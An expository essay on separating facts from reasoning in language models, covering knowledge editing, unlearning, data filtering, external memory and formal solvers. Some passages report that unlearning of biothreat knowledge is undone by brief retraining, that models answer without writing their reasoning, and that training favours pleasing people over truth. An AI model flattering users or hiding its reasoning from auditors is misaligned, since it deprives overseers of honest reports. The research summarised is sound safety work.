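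(v* − W k*) × (k · C⁻¹k*) / (k* · C⁻¹k*)

Suppose C makes no difference and k* is (1, 0). The edit does nothing to a subject with the key (0, 1), but a subject with the key (0.3, 0.95) receives 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

In a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after being edited with ROME. A later method, MEMIT, extends ROME to many facts at once.

The formula implies that editing one fact will disturb others that the model represents in similar ways, even unrelated ones. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found this pattern in three models and five editing methods. Before any edit, they compared the hidden states for pairs of facts at a single middle layer. The more similar the two states were, the more an edit to one fact disturbed the other, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. They picked the 1,000 pairs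 to cover a wide range of disturbance, which probably makes the correlations higher than for random pairs. Still, an engineer could use this comparison to decide which facts to recheck after an edit.

### The club changes but the league does not

A correct edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. When Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, his league and his country of residence changed as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether several thousand edits made such further changes and left intact the related facts that should have stayed the same. Where the edit had worked and the model had given the related facts correctly beforehand, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%.

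An edit about the musician Prince usually carried over to questions that used his full name. Edits carried over less reliably to logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. If a model stores Messi's league separately from his club, ROME's formula won't update the league when the club changes.

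A LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored 29 points higher when the prompt stated the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that" than it did after a ROME edit. The model could evidently draw many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt. The edit had changed an answer without making the new fact equally available for reasoning.

Edited models can also give the new answer when it makes no sense. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to give English instead of French as the actor Danielle Darrieux's native language. The edited model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They tested nine editing methods on four sets of facts. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer after 2,000 edits with MEMIT.

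| Set of facts | Ordinary question, % | Negated question, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly creates a shortcut from a name to a word. The last row doesn't fit this well, because the model in that row rarely gave the new answer to the negated question. Unedited language models also tend to complete negated sentences with the associated word, so editing may not have caused all the errors in the other rows.

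Their other test, in which they asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false, is harder to dismiss. After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary questions on Multi-CounterFact but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the name "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one hidden state at a time from an undisturbed run and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 statements, restoring the middle layers' states at the last token of the name had a strong average effect, mostly through the MLPs, so those layers seemed the obvious place to edit.

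Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

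The comparison is a little unfair to tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. The high scores also mean that an engineer can overwrite a fact almost anywhere in the model, probably because every layer adds to the same hidden state, and a strong enough addition can outweigh the original fact wherever it is stored. The old fact may then remain in the weights, which hardly matters for a fact about a football club but is a serious problem if the aim is to delete dangerous information.

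### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date would take many edits in a row, and the early methods fail at this. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed an editing method called StableEdit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, they made 20,000 edits, 100 at a time, and then tested whether the models gave the new answers.

| New answers given on ZsRE, % | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
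| Before editing | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 86.1 |
| StableEdit | 87.4 | 90.6 |

After editing with MEMIT, the models did far worse than they had unedited. Successive edits can interfere with one another and together move the weights far from their trained values. StableEdit and two other recent methods keep a running average of the gradients from all edits so far, and a measure of their spread, and use both to rescale each new edit. This limits the size of the changes and keeps successive ones nearly at right angles to one another. After 500,000 edits, Mistral-7B still gave the new answer to 74.5% of questions from a test based on Wikidata. In a separate run of 30,000 edits, Llama-3-8B stayed close to its original scores on five general language tests.

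Reasoning with the new facts has improved much less than recall of them. About 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B raised direct recall from 39.1% to 78.9%. On questions that required more than one step, the edited model scored 37.2%, compared with 29.9% in a control run whose edits had practically no effect.

Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticises a common procedure in which the test program feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer, so that an early mistake can't lead to later ones. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, every method did worse. Under a stricter test, *EtCon* (2025) reports that its own method scored best of those compared, averaging between 44% and 57%, but only 24 to 34% of unrelated answers survived the edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a 2% success rate for AlphaEdit after 15,000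 edits to Llama-3 with questions from ZsRE, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 86% after 20,000.

Another approach is to teach the fact in context. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models on a story that contains the new fact and on questions that require using it in several steps of reasoning. Over five batches of edits, performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and MMLU scores did not fall. However, each fact needs its own training material, so this method loses some of the efficiency that made editing attractive.

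### Deleting what a model knows

Unlearning aims to remove some knowledge or skill from a trained model, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Typical methods train the model on two sets of text. On the dangerous set, they push the model's hidden states towards a random direction or one at right angles to their original direction. On the harmless set, they try to keep the hidden states unchanged.

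This is difficult because the two sets share content. Much of the biology behind a vaccine also appears in texts about dangerous pathogens, so a method that scrambles one can damage the other. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier unlearning methods are prone to major side effects. In their tests, circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, also stopped models from answering questions on the topic when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A developer may welcome that as a safeguard, but it affects how a model reads a text as well as which facts it recalls.

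Knowledge that unlearning seems to have removed often comes back. According to O'Brien and colleagues, at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods. Circuit breaking, one of these methods, quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on ordinary, unrelated Wikipedia articles. Those articles can't have taught the model the dangerous facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

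### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a language model to list terms that suggest a document is about such threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

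The filtered models performed at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the other methods they tested.

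The models were modest, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the public test of this knowledge, where always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone, but their results still show only how well the models answer factual questions, not whether they could carry out dangerous work.

Filtering removed facts from the models but left their ability to read intact. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it about as readily as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could therefore keep sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users can reach, but they did not test this. For an open-weight model, the same result is a weakness, because a user can supply the missing text. None of the defences withstood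 retraining combined with supplied passages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

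Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At their largest model size, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used for the model with blanked-out tokens, and about 1/30 of that used for the model with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related harmless subject, and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

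Knowledge was also harder to restore after token removal than after unlearning. Bringing the largest model up to the level of the unfiltered one took 13 times as much text. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much text as after unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies differ in topic, model size and unlearning method, so it is unclear how large the advantage of filtering would be in a frontier model.

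Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that knows no medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Apparently, it only needed to recognise that the material was unfamiliar. Filtered models were worse at telling medical fields apart, so a developer could not easily allow questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious disease.

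Filtering the training data is the best-supported form of separation here, but the developer must decide what to leave out before training begins, so filtering can't remove a danger that someone discovers later. Training can also confine chosen knowledge to particular weights, which the developer could then remove.

### Checking beliefs, inferences and wording one at a time

Researchers have measured the benefits of filtering, at least in small models, but the case for separating abilities so that people can check them rests on argument. If a separated system wrongly answered "No" to the Kenya question, an auditor could look for the faulty step by checking the stored latitudes against an atlas, testing the comparison step on numbers with known answers, and checking that the wording matches the conclusion.

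Testing facts and inferences separately could greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If each of 1,000 facts can occur in 1,000 kinds of inference, an auditor who sees only final answers has a million combinations to test, while one who can test each fact and each kind of inference on its own has 2,000. This assumes that parts which work alone also work together, and there is little reason to trust that assumption in an entangled model.

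Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system with a similar division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model would generate theories that account for the available data and give each a probability. A separate inference machine would use those theories to answer questions:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory and the question)

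Suppose we want to know whether a drug will cure a patient. The world model gives a probability of 0.7 to a bacterial infection and 0.3 to a viral one. The drug works with probability 0.9 if the infection is bacterial and 0.1 if it is viral, so the probability of a cure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A doctor who thinks that figure is too high could see whether the disagreement is about the diagnosis or about how well the drug works.

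Bengio and colleagues see a safety risk in current training because it rewards models for imitating and pleasing people, which can favour a convincing falsehood over the truth. Their proposed Scientist AI would have no goals for what people did with its answers. They suggest that it could also guard other systems by estimating the probability that a planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. The 2025 paper offers a design rather than results from a working system. Dividing the system would not by itself make the theories readable, since neural networks would still have to produce them.

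*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit its model of the world, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Developers might find the concept of "what people want" within that model and train the AI to pursue it. They might also keep only the world model and train a new decision procedure on top of it.

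The essay gives two main reasons to expect a readable picture. First, different learners may converge on the same concepts because those concepts describe the world efficiently, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Second, if many parts of a system must use the same picture, the picture needs a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole picture at once instead of one feature at a time.

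The evidence from current models is mixed. The latitudes and longitudes that Gurnee and Tegmark extracted from Llama-2 suggest that some of the picture has a regular format. But the essay also mentions a ROME edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model described the tower as being in Rome, but did not mention it when writing about Rome. This is weak evidence against a unified picture, because the edit targets the tower's key and may barely affect the key for Rome. The essay suggests that researchers may not have found the unified picture yet, or that models may not yet be capable enough to need one. With both explanations available, it is hard to say what finding would count against the hypothesis.

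### Objections to separation

Strong reasoning does not require separation, since the best models of 2026 prove hard theorems with all their abilities in one set of weights. A developer who divided a model and lost performance would need some other benefit to justify the division. People also have less need to inspect a model when they can check its answer directly, as they can with a proof.

A separated system can still fail at the connections between its parts. If the part that reads Spanish misunderstood "la de Perú", the system would answer the wrong question even with correct latitudes and a sound comparison. People can also misuse these connections, as shown when the filtered models used passages they had never learned from. Even a Scientist AI that only answers questions could become part of an agent if someone wrote a program that repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve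 a goal and carried out each answer.

Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which shows some of the facts and inferences behind the answer without any redesign of the model. This gives only partial access, because models can work out an answer without writing it down. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues cut models' reasoning short on school mathematics, the models often gave the right answer before it had appeared in the text. Separate parts would improve on this only if they had to pass everything through a channel that the auditor can read. In an ordinary transformer, information can always travel through the hidden state instead.

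## Can facts be stored outside the network that reasons?

Facts are hard to edit or delete once a model has learned them, so a developer could try to keep most of them outside the network, in a store such as a database. Anyone can read a database entry for Kenya's capital, and correcting it takes seconds. The network would only have to interpret questions, look up the facts it needs and reason about them.

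### The cognitive core hypothesis

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy argued for building a network that reasons but stores much less knowledge. He thinks training on internet text does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the model solve problems. Removing much of the knowledge would leave a "cognitive core", a small model that keeps its problem-solving methods, recognises when it lacks a fact and looks it up. He guesses a billion weights would be enough, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time.

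One reason to store facts outside the network is to avoid unnecessary computation. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, points out that a model asked to find the most important email in someone's inbox also runs the weights that store the order of the kings of England. Karpathy suspects that stored knowledge also makes models worse at unfamiliar work, because they rely on it too much. *A Technique of Pure Reason* argues that separating facts from reasoning would make models easier to oversee. If a model has to fetch its facts, people can see which ones it is using, and the model can't easily fake this record because it needs the facts to do the task.

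Karpathy had already described the main obstacle in 2024, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Karpathy said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in training text. He expects large models to help rewrite that text into better training material, so models would have to get larger before they could get smaller.

Goedecke doubts that facts and reasoning can be separated so easily. People learn methods from concrete examples and only later apply them more widely, so a network that lost the examples might lose the method as well. Broad concepts may also need many weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a person who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb. The loss-curvature edit gives this objection some support because it damaged arithmetic along with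 recall.

The objection could mean that a network needs facts only while it learns a method, or that it also needs them every time it uses the method. In the first case, a developer could train a model with the facts and remove them afterwards. In the second, a small core would reason less well than a large model, however much it could look up.

### Adding pages when a question arrives

The simplest design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the network unchanged. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Karpathy compares the contents of the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the contents of the prompt to working memory. An operator can update the passages at any time without retraining anything.

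The old facts stay in the weights, though, and can conflict with the new ones. If Kenya moved its capital, a retrieved page might give the new city while the weights still favoured Nairobi, and nothing in the design determines which answer the model would give. Karpathy ran into a similar conflict when he used AI models to help write a program that had its own routine for coordinating eight processors. The models could read the code, but they kept trying to replace that routine with the standard one that most published code uses. Gu and colleagues suspected similar interference in some of their tests with real names.

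### A second network for memory

A developer can also add storage to a finished model by training a second network. One such network, Memory Decoder, builds on the nearest-neighbour language model, an older method that records the hidden state at every position in a large collection of text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the older method finds the recorded states most similar to the current one and combines the tokens that followed them into a prediction. This requires storing a lot of data and searching it for every new token, so Cao and colleagues trained Memory Decoder to predict the result instead.

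Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained memories of this kind with up to 6.9 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The loss for each token is

loss = β × (divergence from the vote) + (1 − β) × (−log p(actual next token))

where the divergence measures how far the memory's probabilities are from the vote, and β sets the balance between the two goals. The main network stays frozen. Both networks read the same text, and the program mixes their predictions:

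final probability = (1 − α) × main network's probability + α × memory's probability

Suppose the main network gives Kenya's old capital a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.05, while an updated memory gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The new capital becomes more probable than the old one only if α, the weight given to the memory, is above about 0.55. Wei and colleagues use a fixed α throughout a test, so raising it to favour new facts would also give the memory more influence over every other word.

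Attaching the largest memory to Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, raised its average score on 17 tests from 29.9 to 37.3. Pythia-12B, which has far more weights than the pair combined, scored 37.2. Wei and colleagues conclude that enlarging the memory is more efficient than enlarging the main network. But this memory is about 17 times the size of the network it supports. It also started from the trained weights of Pythia-6.9B and was then trained on 300 billion more tokens. Because the memory is a full language model, part of the gain could come from its ability to interpret and reason.

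The same memory can serve different models, which is better evidence of separation. Wei and colleagues trained memories with 1.7 billion weights for biology, law and finance. These raised the average score across the three fields by more than nine points in every Qwen3 model they tried, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the largest, the gains were 18.0 points in biology, 9.0 in law and 3.0 in finance. With some further training, the memories also improved two models from another family. An operator could therefore add or remove a whole field of knowledge. But changing a single fact would be no easier than before, because the memory is itself a transformer and stores the fact somewhere in its weights.

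### Lookup tables inside the network

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a network a place for stored phrases from the start of training. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on working out familiar names. In an example they reproduce, a model needed six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to Diana, Princess of Wales. Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup:

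1. At each position, take the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Turn each of these phrases into eight row numbers, using fixed formulas called hash functions. Two phrases may share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. Fetch the rows, which contain numbers learned in training, and join them into one list.
4. Compute a key k and a value v from the list, then add the value to the hidden state h in proportion to how well the key matches it.

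In simplified form, the last step is

gate = σ(h · k / √d)  new h = old h + gate × v

where d is the width of the hidden state and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program rescales h and k before comparing them. A match score of 2 lets 88% of the value through, and a score of −4 lets through only 2%. The surrounding text can therefore suppress an entry that doesn't fit.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. In a speed test, Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion weights out of the graphics processor's memory, which slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

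They also trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them for each token. One had nearly all its remaining weights in experts, the alternative MLPs that a router chooses among, while the other had 5.7 billion of its remaining weights in Engram.

| Test, score out of 100 | Experts only | With Engram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
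| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gain was largest in reasoning and smallest in obscure facts, which is surprising for a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues think the lookups leave more layers free for reasoning. In support, they found that hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the tables held 20 to 25% of the weights not used on each token. At about 60%, the advantage had disappeared.

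With Engram turned off, the trained model kept only 29 to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues caution that a model trained with the tables may behave erratically without them. They focused on these two kinds of test because the results were clearest there.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on two released models by setting every row of the tables to zero. The tables make up 40% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's stored size and 28% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's.

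| % correct, with tables and without | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 52.4, 15.6 | 39.6, 26.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 82.8, 68.4 | 75.4, 65.7 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ-open) | 32.7, 23.4 | 32.9, 27.8 |
| Chinese exam questions (CMMLU) | 89.5, 81.4 | 88.8, 84.3 |

Without its tables, the DeepSeek model still wrote well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. Other measurements suggest that the tables matter most for rare names. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was almost closed at "The" and most open at the pieces of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least-known quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 points for the best-known quarter. The main networks evidently still store many common facts, since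 most of the trivia score remained without the tables. All four tests measure knowledge, so they can't show how much reasoning ability remained.

These large drops show that the models store their obscure facts in the tables, but they don't measure how many more facts the tables let the models store. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the model without Engram did almost as well on PopQA, so it must have stored such facts elsewhere. Moving facts into tables also doesn't make them readable. A row contains learned numbers and can serve several unrelated phrases, so an operator can't correct a wrong capital for Kenya by editing one entry.

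### Hiding facts from the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, kept their facts in a readable database and made the separation earlier still, when they prepared the training text. One of their examples is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio". An ordinary model can predict the date only by memorising it. Zhao and colleagues inserted a lookup before the date and left the database's reply out of the loss:

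| Training text, in order | Counts towards the loss? |
| --- | --- |
| Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Request to the database: Napoleon, birth date | Yes |
| Reply: August 15th, 1769 | No |
| August 15th, 1769 | Yes, but the model can copy the reply |

The model therefore learns to write the request and use the reply, and gains little from memorising the date. When it writes a request during use, the program pauses the model, finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value.

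Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to do the same for about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million facts. They trained language models of up to 382 million weights on the marked text, and ordinary models of the same sizes on the original text. The table shows results for the largest models, with Llama-2 for comparison.

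| Model | Correct statements in written biographies, % | Short statements completed correctly, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| With database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The small model with a database performed nearly as well as Llama-2, which was 18 times its size and had trained on a much broader range of text. Its scores on general language tests did not drop.

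The results without the database show less clearly whether the facts left the weights. On biographies, the model with the database turned off scored about the same as the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary model had stored few of those facts. The statement-completion results are better evidence, because the model's score fell well below the ordinary model's, but it still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some may have been easy to guess, such as the occupation in "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. A log of lookups would therefore not include every fact the model used, which weakens the promised benefit for oversight.

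Deletion worked well in a test with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the data, and a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never been given those entries. The deletion did not harm the model's other abilities. This was a favourable case, because the invented authors could not have appeared in the model's earlier training.

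Ordinary retrieval is still better for some purposes. A model with 355 million weights scored 75.8% on the completion test with four Wikipedia articles in its prompt, compared with 58.7% for the database method. On biographies, the database method scored higher, 23.9% to 20.1%. Each database entry holds a single value for one property of one thing, so the method can't store an explanation or an argument. Zhao and colleagues leave complex reasoning as an open problem.

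### Evidence about the core itself

These designs show that some facts can be stored outside the network, but not how well a small network reasons without them. HRM-Text, a model with one billion weights, is evidence that a small model can learn a lot of mathematics from little text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 40 billion unique tokens of instructions and responses for about $1,500. It solved 84.5% of the school word problems in GSM8K and was competitive with open models of two to seven billion weights that had been trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens.

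HRM-Text has two modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module updates its state three times for each update of the slow one, and the whole cycle runs twice. The loss counts only the response, so the model never has to predict the instruction. Each token in the instruction can also draw on later ones. Wang and colleagues tested these changes using the same amount of training computation each time.

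| Model with one billion weights, % correct | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, predicts all the text | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, predicts only responses | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Also reads the instruction as a whole | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

On GSM8K, the two changes to training account for more of the gain than the new architecture does. This fits Karpathy's view that much of ordinary training is wasted effort. But the training material was already in the form of tasks, which may suit these tests well. HRM-Text also still contains factual knowledge. Nobody removed it, and the model needs plenty of it to score 60.7% on MMLU. The experiment shows that training can be much more efficient, but not that reasoning can do without stored facts.

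Another experiment in 2026 tried to remove chosen facts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, while keeping its logic. The researchers used gradient reversal, which trains a probe to read the facts from the deeper layers and trains the model to make the probe fail. The model's accuracy on those facts fell below 7%. On GSM8K math problems, it began to write out its steps without being told to. The researchers interpret this as reasoning making up for lost recall, but they leave the cause open, and further training can change how a model writes for other reasons. Writing more steps also doesn't mean that the model solves more problems. The facts may not be fully removed either, because a fact that a simple probe can't read may still be in the weights in another form.

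### When memory gets in the way

Adding memory can also make answers worse. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added Engram-style memory to two existing models and tested them on biology and chemistry. The table shows some of the results for biological laboratory protocols, where fine-tuning means training a small set of additional weights.

| % correct | Without memory | With memory |
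| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 53 |
| Questions, Qwen3-8B | 60 | 60 |
| Questions, Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 60 | 39 |
| Putting steps in order, Qwen3-8B | 39 | 43 |
| Putting steps in order, Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 30 | 24 |

Bi and colleagues suggest that memory can supply a missing association in one case and a misleading shortcut in another. The fall from 60% to 39% may more specifically be due to interference between memory and fine-tuning, since neither lowered the score on its own. A model that learns to use its memory from the start, as DeepSeek's does, might avoid this.

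Bi and colleagues address this with a router that uses features of the question to control whether the memory is used, in which layers and how strongly. It avoided the worst losses, scoring 61% on questions with Qwen3-8B. But its gains over the best fixed arrangement were usually small, and they tuned the router separately for each task and model family.

### Experience in the prompt or in the weights

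Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, asked where a robot's experience should be stored. In a simulation, a model with 31 billion weights had to move a robot arm to within five centimetres of a cube. After each attempt it wrote a lesson, and before the next it retrieved lessons and pictures from similar situations. Tu used records of these attempts to fine-tune several versions of the same model and tested each version 100 times.

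Fine-tuning on the lessons, reasoning and actions raised the success rate by only one percentage point over fine-tuning on the actions alone. Giving one of the fine-tuned versions the stored lessons before each attempt raised its success rate by 34 points, with no change to its weights. Tu's preregistered comparison, between slightly different versions, showed a gain of 23 points. With the lessons in its prompt, even the original model succeeded 48% of the time.

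Tu's explanation is that training taught the models an average correction, while a retrieved lesson can fit the particular situation. Suppose an arm reaches two centimetres too far left for some cubes and two centimetres too far right for others. The average correction is zero, which fixes neither error, but a lesson from a similar position gives the right correction.

The contrast between 34 and 1 is less decisive than it looks, partly because the retrieved lessons included pictures, while the lessons used for training were text only. The training comparison was also too small to reliably detect the ten-point gain that Tu had set as the smallest of interest, so Tu withdraws the claim that training can store such memories but does not consider it refuted. On a harder task, retrieval added only six points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 16.4. The main implication for language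 models is that details that apply in one situation are better candidates for retrieval than habits that apply in every situation.

### Which knowledge has to stay in the weights

Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish specific knowledge from common knowledge. Napoleon's birth date is specific knowledge, useful in few contexts and no help in predicting anyone else's. Common knowledge includes the fact that everyone is born to a mother, in a particular place and on a particular day. Without it, a model would have no basis for querying the database for a birthplace.

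For the Kenya question, a database could supply the names and latitudes of the two capitals. To look them up, the model would already need the meanings of "capital" and "further north" and the fact that latitude is the relevant measurement. In principle it could look up any of these too, but it would then need the meanings of the words in the entry, and looking up every word would never end. Karpathy accepts that a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so his core would keep a basic curriculum and leave out esoteric knowledge.

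A core also has to recognise when it needs a lookup. Karpathy assumes it would, but current models often guess instead, especially when a question is full of familiar terms. Zhao and colleagues' models learned when to request a fact by training on examples in which another model had already marked the facts. That works for a birth date in a biography, but the fact missing from a proof might be a theorem from another field, and a model that has never learned the theorem may not recognise that it needs to search for it. None of these experiments tested a small core on such problems.

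## Can reasoning be handed to a separate formal system?

A network that fetched all its facts from a database would still have to reason about them. Developers can move much of that work out as well, by having the model write the problem in a formal language and letting another program do the deduction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the usual arrangement: the model translates the text into formal statements, a solver derives an answer, and the answer goes back into ordinary language. For the Kenya question, the model might write

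latitude(Nairobi) = −1.3  latitude(Lima) = −12.0  Is latitude(Nairobi) > latitude(Lima)?

A solver will always get this comparison right. If Kenya moved its capital, an engineer could update one line without changing the comparison. But the model still had to supply the latitudes, interpret "la de Perú" and translate "further north" into "larger latitude".

A solver searches for a derivation, so the deduction happens outside the language model. A proof checker, such as Lean, only verifies a proof that a person or a model has already written.

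LINC and Logic-LM, both from 2023, were early systems that used solvers. LINC translates a problem into logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each version and takes the majority answer. Logic-LM chooses among several solvers and sends their error messages back to the model to correct its formulas. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) re-ran both systems with five current models, most of them lightweight. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, LINC averaged 78.0% and Logic-LM 83.1%. The same models averaged 80.9% when they reasoned in ordinary language.

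### Socrates and the missing premise

"Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" looks like an easy case. In first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects, their properties and their relations, it becomes

Premise: Human(Socrates)

Conclusion: Mortal(Socrates)

A theorem prover cannot derive Mortal(Socrates) from Human(Socrates) alone, because "Human" and "Mortal" are only labels and no premise connects them. In a world that contains only Socrates, who is Human but not Mortal, the premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The prover can't derive ¬Mortal(Socrates) either, where ¬ means "not", so the right formal answer is "uncertain".

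The argument needs another premise:

∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x))

This means that for every x, if x is human, then x is mortal. The proof now takes two steps:

1. The rule covers everything, so it covers Socrates: Human(Socrates) → Mortal(Socrates).
2. The first premise supplies Human(Socrates), so Mortal(Socrates) follows.

Whoever added the premise had to interpret the speaker as relying on a general rule, recall that humans are mortal, and fill in the sentence the speaker had left out. The prover did none of this. Given ∀x (Human(x) → ¬Mortal(x)) instead, it would have proved that Socrates is immortal. The prover has taken over the deduction, but the other abilities are still mixed together in the formalisation step.

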